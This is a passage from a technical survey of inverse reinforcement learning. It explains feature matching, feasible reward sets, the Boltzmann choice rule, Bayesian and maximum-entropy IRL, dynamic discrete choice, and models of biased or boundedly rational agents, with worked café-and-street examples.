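Her behaviour is the same in every row, so the researcher's choice of λ determines whether the method infers that she hates A. With a large enough penalty, the method returns the useless zero reward. Maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL, which allow for random error in choice, use other rules to choose among rewards.

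### Matching the expert without finding the reward

An engineer who only wants a machine to perform as well as a human expert may not need the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. Drivers trade off speed, following distance, lane position and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they doubted that they could write down the right weights for these factors.

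"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In a driving task, a feature might record whether the car has just hit another car or whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy, so the policy's value is w · μ(π). If the machine's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1. The machine can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without knowing the weights.

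Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list with its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

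At the end, an engineer can test the policies on the list and choose one. Or the machine can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

In the street example, the features record which place the woman is in, and she starts at home. Her feature expectations are 0 for A, 1 for home and 1 for B. If the algorithm starts with the policy "always walk towards A", which gives 1, 1 and 0, the widest margin comes from weights proportional to −1, 0 and 1. The optimal policy for these weights is to walk to B, which matches her feature expectations exactly, so the algorithm stops. If it starts instead with a policy of walking back and forth between home and A, the weights are proportional to −2, −1 and 3. The algorithm finds the same policy, but home now has a negative weight too. Abbeel and Ng point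 out that their method does not necessarily recover the true reward.

They prove that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed depend on the number of features, not the number of states. The bounds are conservative. With 5 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 unit out of a possible 10, about 5,300 demonstrations are enough to guarantee success with 95 percent probability. The guarantee covers only the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. If the roads change, the machine has no feature expectations to match, and the weights it happened to stop with may be wrong.

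### Reporting every reward that fits

An observer can also report all the reward functions that fit the behaviour, known as the feasible reward set, and leave the choice among them for later. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the idea is implicit in Ng and Russell's work, but the first analysis of how much data an observer needs to estimate the set came only in 2021.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates the whole set for a task with a fixed number of steps. A reward function is feasible exactly when, for some numbers V and some non-negative numbers A, the reward for taking action a in state s at step h is:

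r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a) × [1 if the expert never takes a in s at step h, otherwise 0]

The first two terms are potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. The last term is a penalty of any size on the actions the expert avoids. Apart from limits on how large rewards can be, every reward function of this form is consistent with the expert's optimal behaviour.

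Metelli and colleagues also prove that any method needs a number of samples at least proportional to the number of actions, the square of the number of states and the cube of the number of steps. Halving the acceptable error quadruples this minimum. Sampling every state and action equally often comes close to it. Metelli and colleagues assume that the observer can query both the environment and the expert in any state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

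Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities usually change the feasible set only slightly, but this fails if the observer requires rewards to depend on the state alone. Suppose one action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and another leads to A with probability 50.1 percent and to B otherwise. If the agent prefers the second action, it must like A at least as much as B. An observer who misestimates the 50.1 percent as 49.9 percent will conclude the opposite.

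An observer who has to act must choose a policy, even when many feasible rewards could explain the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods for doing this into three groups. Some use an arbitrary feasible reward as if it were the true one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The third group minimises average regret, which is simple to calculate because the policy that does best on average is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid.

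Suppose again that the path between home and B closes, and a robot must either take the woman to A or leave her at home. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, A could be better than home by at most 1 unit a step, while home could be better than A by up to 2. A robot that follows the worst-case rule and must pick one place therefore leaves her at home. A robot that averages equally over all feasible rewards does the same, because the averages are about −0.42 for A, −0.17 for home and 0.5 for B.

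Lazzati and Metelli show that the equal weighting favours some policies over others. On the street, "always walk towards B" is one of eight possible policies, yet it is optimal for a quarter of all reward functions in that range. They derive weightings that treat every policy as equally likely before the observer sees anything, and a formula for the resulting centroid, which an observer can estimate from recorded demonstrations alone. Treating every policy as equally likely is still an assumption, and an observer who expects people to head somewhere in particular might reject it.

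### Watching the agent in other environments

The observer can avoid much of this guesswork by changing the agent's surroundings. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments and show that a few well-chosen ones identify the rewards on states up to scale and an added constant. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, between staying put and moving to the other state. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and a similar process finds the worst. The observer then lets the agent choose between staying in an intermediate state for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30 percent, the intermediate state's reward is 30 percent of the way from worst to best. The observer finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of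 possible odds, for all the states at once. With 100 states, about 24 environments would locate every reward to within a thousandth of the full range.

Few observers can change the world that freely, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. A mouse that always takes the shortest route to square x may want only x, or may also like a square y that lies on the way. By moving the walls, the observer might find that the mouse chooses y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of many attempts to recover these rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square, on average.

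A machine that can't choose the tasks may never identify the reward, but it can still learn to avoid serious mistakes. Amin, Jiang and Singh have a machine propose a policy for each new task, and a human demonstrates the right one whenever the proposal is too poor. The number of mistakes their algorithm makes grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown reward weights, whatever the sequence of tasks.

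Cao and colleagues ask how many environments are enough when the observer cannot design them. Their agents choose better actions more often but never with certainty, so the observer can also learn from the policy how much better one action is than another. Even so, a single environment leaves one number undetermined for each state, because for any set of state values, some reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The street has three places and two actions, so it has six unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only three independent probabilities, one for each place, which leaves three numbers undetermined.

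Two environments, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the only shaping terms that are the same in both are constants. On the street, two discount factors meet this condition, so watching a patient and an impatient person with identical tastes would be enough. Observing behaviour before and after the path between home and B is closed would not be enough, because a potential that gives home and B the same number and A a different one adds the same amount to each action's reward after the closure as before. The observer still can't tell how A compares with the other two. If two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies may produce large errors in the reward even when the condition is met.

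A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. With one step left, the agent weighs only the immediate reward and a final payoff that the observer must already know. With more steps left, it also weighs what comes later. If its tastes stay constant, the change in its behaviour as the deadline approaches lets the observer separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes later. For an agent that starts at A on the street, Cao and colleagues' conditions require only three steps.

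### Choosing the next environment to watch

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer with a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. The observer first watches the expert in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each further demonstration, it picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one of the listed environments.

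They prove that after this first phase, the worst-case regret across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. In an environment not on the list, additional regret may come from parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but in none of the environments the observer could watch. Further demonstrations cannot reduce this additional regret.

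In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes this way from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered evenly in those mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

Villin and colleagues also trained several methods on 100 demonstrations each from small random MDPs and tested them in 1,000 new ones. These are some of the results when the training environments varied unevenly:

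| What the observer learned from | Worst-case regret (hundredths of a unit) |
|---|---|
| Rewards inferred from environments chosen for their information | 12.6 |
| Rewards inferred from environments taken in turn | 19.6 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 20.0 |
| Rewards inferred from one environment | 24.4 |

The proof does not cover the method in the top row because that method skipped the first phase. The version with that phase scored 13.6. The bottom two rows show an exception to Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies. A reward function inferred from one environment did worse in new ones than a copied policy, because part of the reward function was arbitrary and that part influenced planning in the new environments.

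These experiments used small MDPs and simulated experts, and the observer knew exactly how the experts chose their actions. Villin and colleagues show that a mistaken assumption about the expert adds regret in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. For imperfect demonstrators, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead builds feasible reward sets from a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy.

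## Allowing for random error in choice

A single mistake can mislead an observer who assumes that an agent chooses perfectly. Suppose the woman walks to café B on nine mornings and to café A on the tenth. If she chooses perfectly and her tastes are stable, the nine walks to B mean that B is worth at least 4 units more to her than A, and the walk to A means that it is worth at most 4 units more. The observer must conclude that the difference is exactly 4 and that she doesn't care which café she goes to, although she chose B nine times out of ten.

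Real records contain many such slips. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied ten years of decisions by Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine of a given model at the same mileage. Among 37 buses of one model, Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 121,300 to 387,300 miles, so no set of costs makes all of those decisions optimal under that assumption.

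### The Boltzmann rule

Observers usually deal with slips by assuming that better actions are more likely but not certain. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state s with probability:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly choices follow value. In the café case, let D be the extra worth of B's coffee. The walk to B takes 4 minutes longer, so the Q-values differ by D − 4, and the rule becomes:

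P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(D − 4)))

If D is 5, going to B is better by 1 unit. She then goes to B half the time when β is 0, 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent when β is 3. With β at 1, she also goes to B 95 percent of the time if its advantage is 3 units instead of 1, so larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the Boltzmann rule to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Under this axiom, each option has a positive number for its desirability, and people choose it with a probability equal to that number divided by the sum for all the available options. The ratio between the probabilities of two options therefore doesn't depend on which other options are available. If desirability is the exponential of reward, the result is the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1.

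Economists reached the same formula through random utility models, in which the agent adds a random amount ε to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. On a given morning, ε might reflect rain or a wish to see a particular barista. If the amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, the formula above gives the chance that B has the higher total. The spread of the distribution is 1/β, so larger random amounts mean a lower β.

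Two other arguments derive the Boltzmann rule from limits on the agent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from a person who settles for an average reward somewhat below the best available. The Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy of all the ways to choose that give this average, meaning that it spreads the choices as evenly as possible and so adds no further assumptions. A person who always picks the best option has an infinite β, and one who always picks the worst has a β of minus infinity. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that starts out indifferent and uses energy to find out which actions are good. The more energy it can use, the higher its β.

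None of these arguments shows that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that random utility is itself an alternative to the Boltzmann rule, since other distributions of ε give other rules. Economists often choose the Gumbel distribution because it gives a simple formula, whereas a normal distribution requires much more computation.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the Boltzmann rule into Bayes' rule. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, without exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. Their method works as follows:

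1. Choose a prior over reward functions. If most states probably have no reward, for example, the prior can favour values near zero.
2. For a candidate reward function, compute Q\*, the Q-values of an agent that acts perfectly from the next step on.
3. Give each observed action a probability proportional to exp(βQ\*), and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Multiply the result by the prior. This gives the posterior probability of the candidate, up to a constant.
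5. Change the candidate slightly and repeat the calculation. Move to the new candidate if its posterior is higher. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one.

After many repetitions, the method has visited each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited functions is an estimate of the reward. The unknown constant cancels because step 5 uses only ratios.

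The street from the previous section, with home between the two cafés and a discount factor of ½, shows the effect of an error in choice. Suppose the observer considers three reward functions equally likely beforehand, sets β to 0.5, and watches the woman's first step from home on ten mornings. She walks towards B nine times and A once.

| Reward at A, home and B | Advantage of walking to B | Probability of her ten choices | Posterior |
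|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 10 | 5.5 | 0.034 | 0.79 |
| −4, 0, 10 | 9.5 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

An observer who assumed perfect choice would have to keep only the bottom row. An observer who allows for random error treats the slip as evidence against reward functions under which it loses a lot of reward, but doesn't rule any out. The zero reward fits any behaviour under perfect choice, but it does badly here because it predicts that she will wander at random.

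Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated one agent that had not finished learning the best policy and another that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered both agents' rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's, although neither agent followed the Boltzmann rule exactly. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. It returns the single most probable reward function, given a complete optimal policy and a prior that favours rewards near zero.

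### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the feature matching that Abbeel and Ng had introduced. If the expert is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies match the expert's average features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over whole paths that matches the features and otherwise has the highest entropy. When the agent's moves have certain outcomes, this gives each path ζ the probability:

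P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

Here f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, θ gives the reward for each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula omits the rationality parameter β because doubling β would have the same effect as doubling every reward, so θ can absorb it.

To find the weights θ, the algorithm starts with any values and works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes from each place to the destination. These sums give the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the start to calculate how often the model predicts drivers will use each road. If the real drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. It repeats these steps until the predicted features match those of the observed paths. The resulting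 weights also make the observed paths as probable as possible.

Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy IRL to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records and a map of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. A model with the kind of likelihood that Bayesian IRL uses reached 77 percent, and predicting the fastest route reached 72 percent. The two IRL models differed more in the probabilities they gave to real routes, which were typically almost three times as high under maximum entropy.

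### How the two likelihoods differ

Bayesian IRL assigns probabilities to the actions available at each decision point, while maximum-entropy IRL assigns them to whole paths. Suppose a driver can reach a destination by three equally good routes. Turning left leads to the first route, and turning right leads to a fork between the other two. In Bayesian IRL, left and right have the same Q\*, so each has a 50 percent chance, and the two routes on the right get 25 percent each. In maximum-entropy IRL, every route gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues use a similar example.

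The difference comes from the value of the fork. Bayesian IRL gives it the value of the best route onward. Maximum-entropy IRL gives every state a "soft" value:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

For two equal options, this exceeds the value of either one by (log 2)/β, which makes turning right twice as likely as turning left. Ziebart and colleagues consider the Bayesian split a defect, which they call label bias, because it gives equally good routes different probabilities and the best route may not be the most probable. But an even split among routes is reasonable only if the driver sees the two routes on the right as separate options. If those two differ only by one side street, 50 percent for each side may be a better prediction.

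The original maximum-entropy method has a different problem when actions have uncertain outcomes. Rawat and Rust explain that its entropy term also counts randomness in the environment, which makes the modelled agent favour risk, as if it could choose which outcome occurs. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced this term with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

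### Measuring β in the café case

An observer can't infer β, and so how rational somebody is, from choices in a single situation. Suppose an observer sees the woman choose B on 73 percent of mornings. Then β(D − 4) is about 1. She may have a β of 0.5 and value B's coffee 6 units more than A's, or she may have a β of 1 and value it 5 units more. Watching her for years would make the 73 percent more precise, but the two explanations would still fit equally well.

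Changing the walk separates them. Suppose roadworks increase the extra distance to B from 4 minutes to 8. With β at 0.5 and D at 6, the chance of B falls to 0.27. With β at 1 and D at 5, it falls to 0.05. More generally, if the extra walk takes c minutes, the rule can be rearranged as:

log(P(B) / P(A)) = β(D − c)

The graph of this against c is a straight line that falls by β for each extra minute and crosses zero when c equals D. Two distances are enough to draw it.

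The calculation works only if the observer knows how much she dislikes each minute of walking. Suppose she minds walking half as much as the observer thinks, so that each minute lowers her utility by 0.5 units. A β of 1 and a D of 3 would then give the same choice probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, as a β of 0.5 and a D of 6. From choices alone, the observer can't distinguish a more consistent person with weaker feelings about coffee and walking from a less consistent person with stronger ones. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) handles the same ambiguity by first estimating the product of β and a person's costs, then estimating β and dividing the product by it.

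The Boltzmann form also has to be right. Imagine a woman who chooses at random on 54 percent of mornings and perfectly on the rest. The first and last rows of this table agree at both of the distances the observer has seen:

| How she chooses | B, 4 extra minutes | B, 8 extra minutes | B, 12 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5, D = 6 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, D = 5 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
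| Random on 54 percent of mornings, D between 4 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Observing her choices at a third distance would distinguish them. If she still goes to B on 27 percent of mornings when it is 12 minutes further, the Boltzmann rule is wrong for her, and so is the estimate of 6 units that came from it.

According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to set β in advance instead of measuring it. In the café case, an observer who assumed a β of 1 when it was really 0.5 would infer that B was worth 5 units more instead of 6. The same paper reports training a model on simulated experts with four levels of rationality, assuming each level in turn. When there were few demonstrations, the model did best if the assumed level was lower than the expert's true level, probably because a low β keeps the observer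 from drawing overly strong conclusions from a few choices.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Rust's study of bus engines led economists to nearly the same model two decades before maximum-entropy IRL. The usual way to allow for slips was to calculate the optimal decision and add a random error. Rust objected that this is contradictory, because the economist first assumes that the agent optimises and then that the agent randomly departs from the optimum. He instead treated the "error" as information that Zurcher had and the economist lacked, such as the sound of an engine. Zurcher might then have chosen perfectly every month, even though his decisions looked random to someone who knew only the mileage.

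In this approach, called dynamic discrete choice, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a) and accounts for the new values of ε that will arrive in later periods. With Gumbel-distributed ε, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule and the value of each state is the soft value above. A fork has extra value here because a driver with two equally good routes ahead can take whichever turns out better that day.

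To estimate Zurcher's costs, Rust used two nested loops. The inner loop solved the replacement problem for a trial set of costs, and the outer loop adjusted those costs to make Zurcher's decisions as probable as possible. Zurcher also supplied the price of a replacement, about $9,500 for the newer buses and $7,500 for an older model. These prices helped Rust estimate the costs he couldn't see, including the loss of customers' goodwill after a breakdown, just as known walking times help an observer measure D.

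Rawat and Rust conclude that causal-entropy IRL and dynamic discrete choice are almost mathematically identical, but researchers in the two fields interpret the randomness differently. This matters to anyone who uses β to measure rationality. Suppose β is 0.5 and D is 6. If the woman's walks to A are mistakes, each one leaves her 2 units worse off, and a friend who steered her to B would be helping. If she goes to A on days when she has a good reason that the observer can't see, she loses nothing and the friend would be getting in her way. A low β may reflect the agent's errors or the observer's ignorance, and the choice probabilities are the same in both cases.

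Choice probabilities determine only the differences between Q-values, so economists commonly assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. In one recent study of people who read serialised fiction, the anchor was to stop reading, and the researchers assumed its reward was zero. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise requires a known reward for a reference action to determine a unique reward function from people's comparisons.

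A wrong anchor can give a perfect fit and bad predictions. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always explain behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the woman who goes to B 73 percent of the time, with β set to 1, this gives −0.31 for walking to B and −1.31 for walking to A. These rewards fit her choices exactly, but they don't separate the coffee from the walk, so the observer would still predict 73 percent after the roadworks doubled the extra distance.

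In dynamic discrete choice, an agent plans using its own beliefs about the transition probabilities. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that these beliefs match the real probabilities. When they already know the reward, they can drop this assumption and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that took the reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferred how the players thought the direction of each serve affected their chances.

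IRL researchers have developed methods for much larger problems, such as neural networks that learn rewards from recorded transitions without estimating transition probabilities. These methods use what actually happened next in place of what the agent expected, so they still assume rational expectations, though less visibly.

### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann rule treats each choice as an independent random draw. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can take any of three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the observer sees the person take route A four days in a row. If the observer knows that the person wants only a short trip, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first.

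If the observer doesn't know the reward, repetition causes a different mistake, which is to count habitual repeats as separate decisions. Suppose β is 1 and the observer is deciding whether B's coffee is worth 5 units more than A's or only 3. One walk to B favours 5 over 3 by about 2.7 to 1. Thirty walks favour it by about 10 trillion to 1 if each was a separate decision. If she decided once and then repeated the choice from habit, all thirty together provide little more evidence than the first.

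Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to policies instead of individual actions. A policy's prior probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward), and the observer updates these probabilities after each action. After four days of route A, policies that favour route A have become much more probable, so the observer expects route A again. Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted the players' actions far better than the Boltzmann rule did, and about as well as an imitation model trained on much more human data. The model used a known reward function, and it still assumes that people are usually close to optimal.

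### Options that are nearly the same

Luce's axiom also works poorly when some options are near copies of each other, as the economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960. Suppose the woman is equally happy to go to A or B, so she chooses each with probability one half. If the city opens a second, equally good street to B and the observer counts it as a new option, then under the axiom the probability that she goes to B rises to two thirds. An observer who then saw her go to B only half the time would wrongly conclude that she liked it less than A.

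Bobu and colleagues tested this with an online maze. When participants could go round an obstacle by one path on the left or one on the right, 47.5 percent went left. Another group had the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicted that only 23 percent of this group would go left, but 41 percent did. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives less weight to paths that resemble others, predicted 47.5 percent. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from theirs. The second group had only 37 people, so the extra paths may still have had a modest effect.

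The problem is worse for a robot that learns from human movements, because an arm can reach a cup along infinitely many slightly different paths. How the robot samples these paths affects what it infers about the person's preferences.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Under the Boltzmann rule, the chance of a mistake depends on how much the options differ in value, not on how hard it is to tell which is better. Suppose an observer measures the woman's β as 1 from her café visits and then watches her choose between pairs of complicated phone contracts. She picks the better one 60 percent of the time. Using the same β, the observer would infer that the better contract is worth only about 0.4 units more to her. But it may be worth 40 units more, and she may have struggled to understand the small print.

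Some recent methods therefore use more than one β. When people compare pairs of answers from a language model, researchers usually apply one fixed β to every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead lowers β for comparisons that are expected to be unreliable. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, because someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may attend to the cup's height but forget its distance from a laptop. A low β for distance then stops the robot from concluding that the person doesn't care about the laptop.

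Every additional β is another unknown, and the observer needs known costs or other evidence to tell its effect apart from that of a weak preference. A better estimate of β can't fully correct for errors that lean in one direction. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting β to simulated people with such biases was useful but could not always capture their behaviour. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), the inferred rewards were much less accurate when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice than when the observer knew about the biases.

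## Agents with biases, false beliefs or incomplete learning

Random errors average out if an observer watches for long enough, but systematic errors don't. Suppose a woman wants to eat at a vegetarian café, but on nine evenings out of ten she gives in to temptation and stops at a doughnut shop on the way. An observer who expects only random error, and sets β to 1, will conclude that she values doughnuts about 2.2 units more than the café. Watching for a thousand evenings will make the observer more confident in this conclusion without correcting it. To avoid the mistake, the observer must include the bias in the forward model.

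### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues model agents that discount hyperbolically. These agents divide a reward by 1 + kd when it is d steps away, where k sets how impatient they are. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, it changes its mind and takes the $100. An agent with an ordinary discount factor never does this, because each extra day shrinks every reward by the same proportion.

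Sophisticated agents foresee these changes of mind, but naive agents don't. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that on a map like the one Evans and colleagues used, a doughnut is worth 4 units, a meal at the café is worth 11, and k is 1.

| Option | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut shop | 2 | 1.33 |
| Second doughnut shop | 3 | 1.00 |
| Café, walking past the second doughnut shop | 5 | 1.83 |
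| Café, by a longer route | 7 | 1.38 |

A naive agent sets out for the café by the short route. At the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 4 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 3.67, so she goes in. A sophisticated agent knows she would stop at the second doughnut shop on the short route, so she takes the longer one.

The naive agent's path puzzles an observer who expects only random error, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearest shop and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. An observer who allows for temptation can explain the path and use it to set limits on how much the agent values the café. If k is 1 and a doughnut is worth 4, the café must be worth more than 8, or she would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and less than 12, or she would have walked past the second one.

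The sophisticated agent's longer route passes a noodle shop, which is closed. She may instead have gone that way for noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the café. The detour suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was sure the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared their model's explanations with people's. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the agent preferred the café, then rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the sophisticated one. In another, 71 people saw one of the paths without this evidence and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation lower. Temptation explains these paths only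 if the values fall in a narrow range, such as 8 to 12 in the example, so it needs support from other evidence.

In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose a doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the longer route. Of the 50, 54 percent inferred that the agent preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. With so few people, 54 percent is hard to distinguish from an even split, but an even split would still show that people don't simply count choices. The experiment tests only whether the model agrees with people, because the agent was a figure on a map and had no real preferences to check either one's inferences against.

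### Agents that plan only part of the way

People also choose badly because good plans are hard to find. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put this limit in the forward model. Their agent works as follows:

1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops planning.
2. It searches from its current position, favouring steps that seem to lead cheaply to the goal. When the budget runs out, it adopts a partial plan that leads to a promising point.
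3. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then plans again.

The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that predict the agent's moves and less to the others. The observer extends a plan only when that plan runs out, so it doesn't have to solve the whole task in advance for every possible goal.

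Tan and colleagues tested this in mazes where an agent wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one maze, the agent picks up a key, walks on, and turns back for a second key. A planner with a small planning budget would do this if it wanted the gem behind two doors and hadn't thought about the second door at first. In another maze, the agent uses its only key on the first of the doors in front of a gem and can then never reach that gem. The observer can still infer which gem the agent wanted.

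A Boltzmann observer has trouble with the first of these mazes. It assumes that every step contains some random error, so an agent is fairly likely to undo its last few steps by accident, and turning back is only weak evidence of a change of plan. Tan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at several points along ten paths. Their model's estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL, even though the researchers gave Bayesian IRL the full paths in advance. Eight people is a small sample. In a separate test on paths produced by five people, the model's top guess three-quarters of the way through the gem mazes was right 79 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

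An observer can also infer how much computation an agent can use to plan. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, imagine an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to reach. When the path to the orange star is harder to find, though not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. A limited search can explain this change, but the Boltzmann rule can't because it ignores how hard a path is to find. An observer who understood that the agent's search was limited could help by pointing out the first turn toward the orange star.

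Jacob and colleagues infer an agent's search budget without running a separate search for every possible budget. They model agents with anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer. A search 20 steps deep produces the answers for all shallower searches along the way, so checking every budget takes no longer than checking the largest.

They tried the method on three tasks:

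- **Mazes.** For simulated agents that searched 1 to 20 steps ahead, the method recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44 percent of their next moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. This was an easy test, because the simulated agents followed the method's own assumptions.
- **Describing colours.** A speaker had to describe one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener might misunderstand. The least successful pairs' descriptions fitted a speaker who did no such reasoning, while the more successful pairs used a mixture. But the method identified the intended colour no better than a Boltzmann model did.
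- **Chess.** The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The method predicted about 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.6 to 43.8 percent for a rival search model.

Predictions on human data therefore improved only very slightly. The chess result is still good evidence that the budgets measure something real, since players with more time can think further ahead. It is weaker evidence that wants and budgets can be inferred together, because the observer already knew that both players wanted to win.

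### Inferring a robot's task from a few demonstrations

The mazes had only a few possible goals, but a person showing a robot how to tidy a table could have countless goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents each possible intention as a short computer program, such as one that puts the utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, proposes programs from one to three demonstrations. A robot planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrator's actions would have been if that had been the intention. The vision-language model uses the scores to propose better programs, and the cycle repeats.

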